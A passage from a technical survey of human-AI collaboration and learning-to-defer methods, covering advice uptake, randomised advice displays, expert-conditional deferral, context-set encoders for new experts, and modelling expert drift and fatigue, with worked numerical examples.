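The two probabilities in this formula always differ by exactly p_AI − p_H. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad has h = f, so their accuracy becomes p_H + h(p_AI − p_H), which lies between their unaided accuracy and the AI's. They do best by always following the AI if it is more accurate than they are, and by ignoring it otherwise. To do better than both the AI and their unaided selves, a person needs an h sufficiently larger than f.

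*Beyond AI advice* also has data on these rates. It combines ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, including dermatologists looking for skin cancer and members of the public trying to spot faked videos. The AI was right on 77% of cases. On average, it was right and disagreed with the person in 21% of cases, and people switched to its answer in 34% of those cases. It was wrong and disagreed in 13%, and people switched in 20% of those. With these averages, the rearranged formula gives a gain of 0.21 × 0.34 − 0.13 × 0.20, or about 4.5 percentage points. The averages also imply that people were right about 69% of the time without advice, so with advice they would still be a few points below the AI.

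The study attributes this to people being poor at telling right advice from wrong and too reluctant to change their minds. Explanations did not clearly reduce either weakness.

A human expertise model could estimate each part of the formula separately: the expert's unaided accuracy on the case, the AI's chance of being right, and the two rates of switching. A bank could then predict how an analyst would do with a more accurate AI. But this assumes h and f would stay the same, and people may well follow an AI more often once they learn it has improved.

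### Errors shared with the AI

In the worked example, advice changes where the person's errors fall as well as how many there are. When the AI is right, the person's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.85. When the AI is wrong, it falls from 0.70 to 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. For 100 cases, this gives:

| | Errors where the AI is right (80 cases) | Errors where the AI is wrong (20 cases) | Total errors |
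|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Person with advice | 12 | 11.6 | 23.6 |

The AI is wrong in a fifth of the cases, but almost half of the advised person's errors occur in those cases. This happens because wrong advice adds errors there, while correct advice removes errors in the other cases.

This matters most when a person is there to check the AI. The advised person is more accurate overall but a weaker safeguard, because they contradict only 8.4 of the AI's 20 mistakes, compared with the 14 they would have contradicted unaided. A bank that picked reviewers by their predicted accuracy after advice could favour those who follow the AI most readily.

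The advised person does raise fewer needless objections, 12 instead of 24. If every objection leads to an expensive investigation, this reduction may be worth some missed errors. The value of a review therefore depends on how likely the reviewer is to be right when the AI is right and how likely the reviewer is to be right when the AI is wrong. Overall accuracy combines these two probabilities into one number.

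*Beyond AI advice* proposes keeping the judgments separate. A person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. With the figures above and an equally skilled second person, this gives

0.56 + 0.14 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.70 = 0.826,

which beats the AI's 0.80. It needs the second person in 38% of cases. It also corrects 9.8 of the AI's 20 mistakes. If both people had seen the AI's advice and were otherwise independent, they would both have to reject it, and would correct only 0.42 × 0.42 × 20 = 3.5.

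Across the ten datasets, this procedure was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than always giving people advice. It needed the tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases. However, on cases the AI got wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate than advice. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements when it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% when it was wrong. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, the tie-breakers would have been about equally accurate in both situations. Many cases that mislead the AI seem to mislead people too, even when they haven't seen its answer.

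Comparing the study's estimates suggests that seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 5.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 5.3 points when the AI was wrong.

### Experiments with randomised displays

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested how much the form of the advice matters. They recruited 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars and asked each whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw advice from a language model, which was right on exactly 75% of listings. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to each of four displays. One showed only the overall advice. The others added the model's separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or both.

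| Display | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Every group was less accurate than the advice it received. Across all four groups, people overrode the advice in 30.5% of decisions, and the advice was right in about two thirds of those cases.

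The fuller displays mainly made people follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. From the first row to the last, people followed correct advice 9.6 percentage points more often and overrode wrong advice 8.4 points less often. When the advice is right 75% of the time, this raises their accuracy by 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points. If people responded the same way to advice that was right less than 47% of the time, the fuller display would lower their accuracy, so a display that helps on one group of cases can do harm on another where the AI is weak.

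Showing the separate verdicts changed almost nothing unless they agreed with each other. When they agreed, showing them raised the rate of following correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut the rate of overriding wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed.

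This evidence is stronger for compliance than for accuracy. The separate verdicts raised accuracy by 2.2 points on average, which was not significant in the planned test, and explanations raised it by 2.9 points, which was significant. Everyone received advice, so the experiment can compare the displays with one another but not with no advice.

*A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Collab-CXR, a dataset from a larger experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past cases. The radiologists worked with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. For each possible finding, they gave a probability instead of a yes or no.

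*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) explains how the experiment combined three designs, which support different comparisons:

- In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 different cases, 15 under each combination of AI predictions and clinical history. No radiologist saw the same case twice.
- In the second, 33 radiologists read every case under all four combinations, in separate sessions.
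- In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 cases and then reviewed the same cases with the AI's predictions. Any improvement could come from the AI or from a second look.

The first design is the closest to what a human expertise model needs, because it randomised the display and avoided repetition. For cases without clinical history, it has 2,385 readings with the AI and 2,385 without it. That is about seven readings of each case under each display, enough to compare roughly how radiologists in general do on a case with and without the AI.

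Each radiologist's response to the AI is much harder to estimate than the average response. If a radiologist is right about some finding in 80% of cases, the difference between two averages of 15 cases each has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so an effect of 5 points would be too small to detect in one person's record. Using many findings per case helps, but less than it would if findings in the same patient were unrelated. Estimating individual responses therefore requires partial pooling, with most of the weight on the average response.

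The definition of a right answer is also weaker than in fraud detection. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* measures accuracy against the average probability given by five expert radiologists, so a radiologist who notices something the panel missed counts as less accurate.

### Predicting one person's response to advice

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* used data from 140 of these radiologists to look for traits that predict who benefits from the AI. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict this, and less accurate radiologists did not consistently gain more. The AI's errors mattered more, as inaccurate predictions made radiologists perform worse.

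*Beyond AI advice* suggests something similar. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, a person's unaided accuracy strongly predicted their accuracy with advice. But strong and weak performers did not differ systematically in how well they told right advice from wrong or in how readily they accepted advice.

Mishra and colleagues found one trait with some predictive value, knowledge of cars. Each standard deviation of expertise was associated with about 18% higher odds of overriding wrong advice. Overall accuracy hardly differed between participants beyond chance, since individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.115 and chance alone would produce about 0.12 with 16 answers each. An expert index would have been nearly useless in that experiment, but accuracy differed greatly between listings.

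These results suggest a modest way to extend the model. Each expert keeps their own constant for general accuracy, and the effect of the display depends mostly on the case and on how likely the advice is to be right. In the notation of the earlier logistic models, with d equal to 1 if the expert saw the advice and 0 if not, the score could be

g(x, j, d) = a_j + b·x + d(t_j + v·x),

where t_j is expert j's own response to advice, partially pooled across the team, and v captures how the effect of advice varies with the case.

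Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, use predictions of this kind to decide when to withhold advice. In their model, advice is always correct. A person attends to it with probability θ and otherwise answers correctly with probability α, their unaided accuracy. The probability of a correct answer is therefore α without advice and θ + (1 − θ)α with it. Unneeded advice lowers θ, which makes later advice less effective.

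With α = 1 on familiar tasks and 0.3 on unfamiliar ones, a strategy that planned ahead gave advice about half the time. Its simulated users were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 83.6% with constant advice and 65.1% with no advice. When α on familiar tasks was 0.8 or lower, constant advice was the best strategy. Steyvers and Mayer did not test their assumptions on people, and they assumed perfect advice, which removes the main danger found in the experiments above.

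### Choosing the expert and the advice together

If the effect of advice depends on who receives it, the bank should choose the expert and the display together. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) sets up a small version of this choice with Collab-CXR. For each case, the options are to use the AI's probability directly, ask a radiologist who sees only the X-ray, or ask a radiologist who also sees the AI's assessment. Both radiologist options have the same extra cost.

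Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, treat the general problem, with several experts and several sources of information that cost money. In their example, a bank can request an account's recent transactions or a report on the device used. The system picks an expert j and a source k before it sees what the source contains, and k = 0 means no advice. The best choice is the pair with the lowest value of

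P(m_j ≠ y | x, j, k) + β_j + γ_k,

where β_j is the fee for the expert and γ_k the fee for the source, both measured in errors. A fee of 0.05 means that the source is worth buying only if it prevents more than one error in twenty cases.

Since the contents are still unknown, this probability is an average of the extended model's outputs over what the source might reveal:

P(m_j = y | x, j, k) = Σ_e P(e | x, k) × P(m_j = y | x, j, e).

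Here is an example with two analysts who charge the same and a device report that costs 0.05:

| | Error without report | Error with report | Cost without report | Cost with report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Analyst 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The best choice is analyst 2 with the report. A system that first picked the analyst with the better unaided accuracy would choose analyst 1, for whom the report isn't worth buying, and end up with a higher cost of 0.20.

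Training one rule to choose the expert and another to choose the advice can also fail if the two training losses are multiplied together. Montreuil and colleagues show that this makes an expert look worse because of an option nobody would use. Suppose one expert has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and another has a loss of 0.20 either way. The first is better, since the system can withhold the advice. But with exponential losses, the combined training compares 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 for the first expert with 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40 for the second, and picks the second.

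Their own method estimates the error probability of each pair directly, with the help of a reference expert who never receives advice. The model learns three probabilities for each case:

- p, the probability that the reference expert is wrong
- a, the probability that the pair is wrong when the reference is right
- b, the probability that the pair is wrong when the reference is wrong

The pair's overall error probability is then (1 − p)a + pb. With p = 0.2, a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, it is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The formula holds whether or not the errors are independent.

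The same model can describe the person who received advice in the earlier example. If the AI is the reference, then p = 0.20, a = 0.15 and b = 0.58, and the overall error probability is 0.236, as before. This version of the model also gives the figure a bank needs for a reviewer, which is 1 − b, the chance that the person will be right when the AI is wrong.

The method uses a reference expert because advice is expensive to collect. A training record shows how an expert did with a source only if someone collected advice from that source, while the reference expert's result is available for every record with a known label. The method can therefore estimate p from all of these records and needs the ones with advice only for a and b. Montreuil and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which a quarter of the records had advice and the reference was highly informative (a = 0.1, b = 0.9). The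 variance of the estimated error rate was 47.5% lower than with a plain average of the records with advice. There was no gain when the pair's errors were unrelated to the reference's.

They also ran the method on FEVER, a collection of factual claims that are supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the evidence. The advice consisted of retrieved text passages, from four sources that differed in the number of passages and the search query. All three experts were models: two Qwen language models and DeBERTa, a smaller text classifier. The table shows the average cost per claim, which is the error rate plus fees:

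| Fee level for advice | Reference method | Earlier method, scoring all pairs together | Choosing an expert without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.555 | 0.563 | 0.627 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.627 |
| 10 | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.627 |

Most of the improvement comes from having advice available at all. The reference method is better than the earlier one by only about 0.008, though its average was lower at every fee level tested. The experts' own fees were between 0.03 and 0.05, so even with free advice the chosen expert was wrong on about half of the claims. The researchers also chose among versions of each method using the same claims they report results on, which tends to make results look slightly better than they are.

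When the amount of advice was limited, it was usually better to collect a little for many claims than all of it for a few. With 11,248 pieces of advice, one source for each claim gave a cost of 0.601, and all four sources for a quarter as many claims gave 0.627. The earlier method did best with the two smallest amounts of advice. Results were similar on a set of card transactions, again with models as experts.

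Because the experts are language models, the researchers can see what every expert would have done under every display they tested. A model can classify the same claim without advice and then with each of the four sources, and the first attempt has no effect on the others. Getting these comparisons from people is the hardest part of the problem, because an analyst who has already decided a case can't look at it afresh. The 33 radiologists who read each case four times could do so only in separate sessions.

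The method could be adapted to people by using the classifier as the reference, since its answer is available for every case, and choosing both the analyst and the display at random with known probabilities. But each record would cover only one analyst with one display. A bank with 26,100 records, nine analysts and five displays would average 580 records for each analyst-display pair, a fifth of what Alves and colleagues had for each analyst, so it would have to rely on partial pooling across displays as well as people.

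## New experts and experts who change

When a bank hires a tenth analyst, an expert index is no use until the newcomer has answered enough alerts for the bank to retrain the model. The index also stays the same when a person changes, so the model's output for analyst 4 on a given alert will be the same even if analyst 4 has worked for nine hours without a break or just returned from a year's leave.

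Replacing the expert's index with a sample D of their past answers addresses both problems. The model then predicts q(x, D), the probability that the expert who gave those answers is right on a case with features x. Without retraining the model, the bank can apply it to a new expert by collecting a small sample of their answers, and to an expert who has changed by replacing the old sample with a recent one.

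### Learning to defer to a population

Tailor and colleagues developed this idea as learning to defer to a population. They assume that each expert e is drawn at random from a population and gives answer m with probability P(m | x, y, e). A hospital trains the system on some members of the population and later uses it with others. This can work only if the new experts have something in common with those it was trained on. Tailor and colleagues argue that radiologists who might work at the same hospital do, because they have had similar training and certification.

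The system's description of an expert is a context set, a sample of B past cases with the features, the true label and the expert's answer for each:

D_e = {(x_1, y_1, m_1), …, (x_B, y_B, m_B)}.

A radiologist could produce such a set by diagnosing a few historical cases as a warm-up before a shift. The true diagnoses are already known, so the set is ready immediately.

Tailor and colleagues compared two ways of using a new expert's context set. Fine-tuning starts from an identity-blind model and adjusts its weights with a few steps of gradient descent on that set. After too few steps the model still describes the average expert, and after too many it overfits the set's fifty answers. They also tried a version that simulates the fine-tuning during training, but found it hard to keep both the classifier and the deferral rule accurate.

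The alternative is an encoder, a network that turns the context set into a short list of numbers. It converts each of the B past cases into a vector r_b and takes the average,

ψ = (r_1 + … + r_B) / B.

A second network combines ψ with the features of the new case and outputs a score for deferring. The average doesn't depend on the order of the answers and can be computed from any non-empty context set. Adapting to a new expert takes one pass through the encoder and changes no weights.

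The plain average gives every past case the same weight. Tailor and colleagues therefore added attention, which compares the new case with each past case and gives more weight to similar ones. Suppose an analyst's context set has five stolen-identity alerts, all answered correctly, and five laundering alerts, only one answered correctly. The plain average of the outcomes is 0.60. For a new laundering alert, attention might give each past laundering alert a weight of 0.18 and each stolen-identity alert 0.02, so the weighted average is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.28. The real system averages vectors instead of outcomes, and the network that receives the result can learn to move an estimate based on so few answers closer to what is typical of the population.

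They tested these methods on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and HAM10000, a set of skin lesion photographs. Training used ten synthetic experts, each always right on one class (five for the traffic signs) and right with probability p on the others. For the test, they replaced five of the ten with new experts. Context sets had 50 answers, or 140 for skin lesions. When p was 0.1, making the experts nearly pure specialists, the encoder clearly beat an identity-blind system, and by a wider margin than fine-tuning did. The gap narrowed as p rose to 0.95, where the experts are almost interchangeable.

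Another test isolated the effect of attention using CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories in 20 groups of five. The system only had to name the group. Each expert knew 12 categories, three in each of four groups, but the 100 answers in the context set listed only groups, so the system had to compare the images to find out that an expert knew one kind of vehicle but not another in the same group. Attention outperformed the plain encoder, and outperformed fine-tuning by a wider margin.

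An expert may also arrive with no context set. The fine-tuned system then treats the newcomer as average. The encoder has no guaranteed behaviour, but in a test it left nearly 99% of cases with the classifier. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe, and it probably is for the next patient, but a newcomer who gets no cases doesn't build up a record.

A context set of 50 answers is less informative about real people than these experiments suggest. If someone is right 80% of the time, 50 answers give an estimate of their overall accuracy with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Spread over ten classes, that is five answers per class, and the standard error for each class is 18 points. The synthetic experts were always right on their special classes, which makes a speciality much easier to find.

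### Skills tied to class labels

Encoders can also generalise poorly to experts whose behaviour was absent from training, as Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025) found in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*. The same group's *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (2026) attributes this to the architecture. The encoder receives its information about each class in a fixed position, so the network can learn a shortcut such as "defer if the third position shows high accuracy". This works while the hospital's specialists are strong on class 3, but it doesn't detect a new dermatologist's equal strength on class 6.

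The objection rests on a symmetry. Renumbering the classes consistently in the labels, the classifier's outputs and the expert's record changes nothing about the patient or the doctor, so the best decision about who should answer stays the same. A standard encoder may still change its decision, because its weights are tied to particular positions.

Strong and colleagues replaced the encoder with an explicit profile. For each class k, they count the expert's n_k past answers and the t_k that were right, and apply the beta-binomial formula with α = β = 1:

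estimated accuracy μ_k = (1 + t_k) / (2 + n_k)

variance = (1 + t_k)(1 + n_k − t_k) / [(2 + n_k)²(3 + n_k)].

With a beta prior of α = β = 1, an expert who was right on 9 of 10 cases has an estimated accuracy of 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.10. For an expert who was right on 90 of 100, the estimate is 0.89 and the standard deviation is 0.03. This prior moves estimates towards 0.5, and moves them further when the record is short. Partial pooling would move them towards the team mean instead, which is usually a better guess.

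The deferral network then receives six numbers, chosen by role instead of by class. Suppose the classifier gives a lesion a 0.55 probability of being a melanoma and 0.40 of being a harmless mole. The expert has been right on 9 out of 10 melanomas and 19 out of 20 moles, and moles are the expert's best class. The inputs are:

- the classifier's probability for its top-ranked class, 0.55
- the classifier's probability for the expert's best class, 0.40
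- the expert's estimated accuracy on the top-ranked class, 0.83, and its variance, 0.011
- the expert's estimated accuracy on the best class, 0.91, and its variance, 0.004.

None of these indicates that the top-ranked class is melanoma. Renumbering the classes doesn't change their roles or the six numbers.

A hospital can also start the profile from a doctor's own assessment. With the setting that Strong and colleagues recommend, a doctor who claims an accuracy of 0.9 with full confidence is credited with eight imaginary answers, 7.2 of them right, and the estimate starts at 0.82. If the doctor's true accuracy is 0.50, the estimate will average 0.66 after ten real answers and 0.53 after a hundred, so an inflated claim distorts the estimate most at the start.

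Finding an expert's best class can take many answers. Strong and colleagues prove that the profile identifies it with probability at least 1 − δ if every class has at least

n = 2 ln(2K/δ) / Δ²

answers, where K is the number of classes and Δ is the gap in accuracy between the best class and the next. For ten classes, a gap of 0.2 and 95% certainty, that is 300 answers per class. The bound is cautious, but their context sets are far smaller, so the "best class" will often be a guess. The variances among the inputs let the network discount it.

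An unofficial online summary of *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* gives the results below. The scores are system accuracies averaged over different deferral rates. The last column shows the better of two versions of Tailor and colleagues' encoder.

| Images | New experts compared with training | Identity-free | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Similar | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Skin lesions | Different | 0.77 | 0.73 |
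| Blood cells | Similar | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Blood cells | Different | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| ImageNet-16H | Different | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The medical experts were simulated, and their accuracy varied strongly between classes. When accuracy varied less, all the methods did about equally well. The 3-point gain on ImageNet-16H is the most relevant to a working team, because real people labelled that dataset's distorted photographs. The 2025 version had reported relative improvements of up to 28%, while the largest in this table is about 8%.

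With the class names hidden, the system can't learn, for instance, that doctors who are good at one disease tend to be good at a related one. This seems to have mattered little in these tests, since the identity-free system was ahead even with experts like those in the training data.

In the blood-cell test, the method also needed only 120 answers from each expert, rather than one for each of the 11,959 training images. It reduces labelling by giving credit for deferral only when a case belongs to the expert's estimated best class. An expert who is nearly as good on a second class earns no credit there, and the resulting deferral score is not the probability that the expert is correct. That probability can be calculated from the expert's profile as Σ_k P(y = k | x) × μ_k, but like any confusion matrix, the profile averages over all cases in a class.

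### Getting by with fewer answers

Ramgolam and colleagues keep Tailor and colleagues' encoder but reduce the number of expert answers needed to train it. They first train a human expertise model, a network that takes an expert's context set and an image and predicts whether the expert will be right. It learns partly from images that the expert never labelled. If it is at least 95% confident about a slightly altered copy of such an image, training pushes it to give the same prediction for a heavily distorted copy. The trained network then generates a simulated answer from every expert for every training image, using the true label if it predicts that the expert would be right and a random wrong label otherwise. They train the deferral system on these simulated answers.

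With 100 real answers from each of ten synthetic experts, the system with the plain encoder was 89.1% accurate on CIFAR-10, nearly 13 points above the classifier alone. On traffic signs, it was 92.9% accurate with 86 answers per expert, compared with 74.8% for the classifier and 90.2% for an identity-blind system. Around 50 answers closed most of the gap to a system trained on complete records. The smallest number tested was 20, or two per class on CIFAR-10.

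Such small numbers are enough because these experts are either always right or always wrong on a class, so one answer per class shows which. A real expert who is right 70% of the time on a class has a 49% chance of getting two out of two right and looking perfect. Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a starting set in which the expert is consistently right or consistently wrong on each class, but few people are that consistent.

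Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, used conformal prediction instead of training a deferral system. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's output into a set of plausible labels. They take 1,000 labelled images, measure how improbable each true label was according to the classifier, and set a threshold that the true label passes in a chosen share of cases, such as 99%. For a new image, every label that passes the threshold goes into the set. If the set contains only one label, the classifier answers.

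If the set contains several labels, such as cat and dog, the method picks the expert with the highest accuracy on past cases where both the expert's answer and the truth were cat or dog. It would choose someone who is right 88% of the time overall but 97% within this pair over someone who is right 95% overall but 80% within the pair. A team can add or remove experts at any time, because the method stores only a confusion matrix for each one.

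However, the score can overrate an expert. Mislabeling half of all cats as frogs doesn't lower an expert's score when the set is cat and dog, because those answers fall outside the set. The method also offers little for yes-or-no decisions. A fraud alert has only two possible labels, so any set with more than one label contains both. The score is then just the analyst's overall accuracy, and every deferred alert goes to the same person.

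Bary and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, in which 2,571 people each labelled 200 CIFAR-10 images. With one classifier that was 92.4% accurate, the system got 99.6% of images right, compared with 98.95% from always asking the most accurate of the roughly 50 people who had labelled the image. The system consulted a person on about 63% of images. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, so the result is slightly optimistic. Accuracy fell when they limited the method to 50, 100 or 150 past answers per person, and at around 150 it dropped below that of the most accurate people. That comparison is harsh because it assumes someone already knows who the most accurate people are.

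The table compares how many answers each approach used.

| Method | Answers from each expert in training | Answers from a new expert |
|---|---|---|
| Tailor and colleagues | One per training image | 50 to 140 |
| Identity-free deferral | 120 (blood cells) | 120 (blood cells) |
| Ramgolam and colleagues | About 50 to 100 | 50 |
| Bary and colleagues | None | 50 to 200 |

### People whose accuracy changes

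A context set describes an expert as they were when they gave the answers in it. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* collects evidence of how quickly that description can go out of date. In one study, 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Another study compared 117,402 draft reports by radiology residents with the final versions. Agreement between them worsened during the day and recovered somewhat after midday, though less so towards the end of the week.

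Large drops in accuracy within a session can be rare. In CIFAR-10H, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first hundred images to the second for only 18 of the 2,571 people.

Using only recent answers helps when an expert's accuracy changes, but a short record is noisy. Suppose an analyst's accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.70 twenty answers ago. The last hundred answers would be expected to average 0.86, far above the analyst's current accuracy. The last twenty would be expected to average 0.70, but with a standard error of 0.10, so the observed average could easily be 0.60 or 0.80.

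Newcomers are a special case because they are often still learning. Psychologists describe practice with a power law, in which each further improvement takes longer than the last. One of the drift study's simulated experts follows such a curve and is right on answer number t with probability

1 − 0.35 × t^(−0.8).

This rises from 0.65 on the first answer to 0.94 on the tenth and averages 0.88 over the ten, so a context set made of those answers would underestimate the newcomer from then on. A radiologist's warm-up cases have the opposite fault, because they measure accuracy when the radiologist is fresh and are a poor guide to accuracy at the end of the shift.

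A change in an expert's accuracy, like an error in estimating it, matters only if it changes who should answer. For example, an analyst may be right on 95% of one type of alert in the morning and 85% in the afternoon. The analyst should handle these alerts all day if the classifier is right on 80% of them, but only in the morning if it is right on 90%.

### Learning a person's timetable

The drift study tested two ways of following such changes. One gives the system a separate deferral output for each step of a session, so that case 10 and case 40 can have different rules. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary z of the session from one case to the next:

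z_t = f(z_{t−1}, features of case t, last known outcome).

The last known outcome is the most recent record of whether the expert was right. The network receives the true outcome at every step during training, but in use it receives one only after a deferral and otherwise keeps the old value.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers chose three of the 18 people whose accuracy had dropped. Annotator 454 was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004 had a brief lapse, with accuracy falling to about 0.15, and then recovered. Annotator 54 improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers turned each person's record into a curve with 50 steps and simulated an expert who followed it, with the same chance of being right on every image at a given step. The table shows the accuracy of the combined system in percent:

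| System | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about time | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| Separate output for each step | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Recurrent, with feedback | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Recurrent, without feedback | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

The recurrent network scored 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points higher than a system that ignored time. Almost all of this gain came from learning the curve that the expert followed. Withholding every outcome reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points, because an expert who always follows the same curve is predictable from the step number alone.

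The researchers then replayed the three people's actual answers, which also reflect how hard each image was. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance with 200 answers. This supports the results from the simulated expert, whose accuracy didn't depend on the image. It doesn't show that anyone's decline is predictable, because the curves came from the same 200 answers. Testing that would have required a second session from each person.

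It is also unclear how much real experts drift. In a test with chest X-rays, the researchers took the pattern from the study of residents' reports and scaled it to the accuracy of real radiologists. The resulting changes were too small to affect who should read an image, so they multiplied the swings within each day by three or six. The recurrent system then raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.792 to 0.836 for one group of residents and from 0.774 to 0.806 for another. These are gains a system could make if radiologists' accuracy varied widely within a day.

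A human expertise model may be able to get much of the benefit from one extra feature, the time since the shift began. In logistic form, the score would be

g(x, j, t) = a_j + b·x + c_j·t,

where c_j is how fast expert j tires, partially pooled across the team. A lunch break would need a more flexible function of t. The version with a separate output for each step used time in much the same way, and it did about as well as the recurrent network.

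### Departures from the pattern

Feedback should matter more when the expert does something new. To test this, the researchers lowered the simulated expert's accuracy by 15 percentage points for five steps, without retraining. During these dips, feedback improved the recurrent network by 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three annotators. These gains were larger than on the usual curve, but still small. In the deepest dips, the version with separate outputs, which receives no feedback, matched or beat the recurrent network. It gained 2.80, 1.38 and 0.15 points over the system without time, while the recurrent network gained 2.43, 0.74 and 0.15.

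Late feedback was worse than unreliable feedback. For annotator 454, immediate outcomes improved predictions by 0.36 points. The gain fell to 0.15 when outcomes arrived only every ten steps, and to 0.27 when 30% of them were reversed at random. Occasional wrong outcomes partly average out, but late ones describe the expert at an earlier time.

The recurrent network could also perform poorly in sessions longer than those it was trained on. When the session ran for ten extra steps and annotator 54's simulated accuracy was 10 points below its last level, the network did 1.6 points worse than the system that ignored time. Reusing the last of the separate outputs never did worse than that system.

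### Fatigue that depends on workload

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, the expert tires at the same rate whether the system defers every case or none. The study summarises a 2026 paper on fatigue-aware deferral in which accuracy instead depends on how much work the person has done. Accuracy first rises as the person settles in, then falls as fatigue builds up. The drift study used this pattern in a hate speech test, with a simulated expert whose accuracy starts at 0.85, peaks at 0.99 and falls towards 0.60. The recurrent system gained 1.3 points in that test.

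If experts tire as they work, each deferral to them makes later ones less valuable. Suppose an analyst is right on 95% of the first 20 alerts of a shift and 75% of the rest. The classifier is right on 90% of the 20 alerts that arrive in the morning and 60% of the 20 that arrive in the afternoon. A system that only compares current accuracies gives the analyst all 40 alerts, and 19 + 15 = 34 are judged correctly. Giving the classifier the morning alerts and the analyst the afternoon ones raises the total to 18 + 19 = 37, because the analyst is still fresh in the afternoon.

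The fatigue-aware method plans ahead in this way, using reinforcement learning and a limit on how much it may defer. But it has to assume the form of the fatigue curve. A recurrent network can learn any curve that recurs in its training records, although it would need records with different workloads to separate the effect of workload from the effect of time.

### Recoveries that go unseen

The system finds out whether an expert was right only after consulting that expert. If its estimate of the expert's accuracy is too high, it keeps deferring, and the expert's mistakes bring the estimate down. If the estimate is too low, the system may stop deferring, and the estimate can then stay low forever because no new answers correct it. Suppose a bank's analyst normally has a 0.90 chance of being right on an alert and the classifier has a 0.80 chance. After a bad night, the analyst drops to 0.70,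 the estimate follows, and the system stops deferring. The analyst is back at 0.90 the next day, but the system gets no new answers from the analyst, so the estimate stays at 0.70. Over the next 1,000 alerts, the bank gets about 100 fewer right answers than it would have by deferring to the analyst.

A learned timetable solves this only for recoveries that happen on schedule, such as after lunch. For other recoveries, the drift study suggests occasionally deferring solely to gather feedback. Sending the analyst one alert in twenty would give 50 outcomes per 1,000 alerts, which is usually enough to distinguish an accuracy of 0.70 from 0.90. If the analyst's accuracy were still 0.70, there would be about five fewer right answers.

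*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* studies this kind of learning. Its method updates after each case and learns the outcome only for whoever it chose. Its regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best rule it could have used, is guaranteed to grow no faster than T^(2/3) over T cases, so with eight times as many cases the bound on regret per case halves. Under a further condition on how noisy the data are, regret grows no faster than √T. These bounds describe long-run performance and don't ensure that the system will catch a two-hour lapse.

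The model can also let an old estimate drift back towards the person's usual level. In the example, the analyst's usual log-odds of being right are 2.20 and the estimate has fallen to 0.85. If the model halves this gap for every hour without new evidence, the estimate after one hour is 1.52, or a probability of 0.82. That is above the classifier's 0.80, so the system tries the analyst again. How fast the estimate should drift back depends on how long people's bad spells last, which the bank would have to estimate from its records.

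All of these methods need prompt feedback on whether an answer was right. A senior colleague may correct a radiologist's draft within hours, but a bank may learn only weeks later that an application it accepted was fraudulent. Feedback that late can still show that an analyst has improved over several months, but it comes too late to show that the analyst is tired this afternoon. To account for tiredness, the bank has to rely on the hour of the shift and the analyst's results on earlier afternoons.

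## Learning from incomplete and uneven records

For each past alert, a bank's log usually holds the alert's features, the name of the analyst who handled it and that analyst's answer. According to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), many organisations have similar data, with one expert's decision on each case and no verified correct answer. Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva (2025), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Assessing Experts’ Decision Quality*, add that verified outcomes are expensive and cover only some of the decisions. Each analyst's caseload is also rarely a random sample, because supervisors choose which analyst handles which alerts.

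### One answer per case

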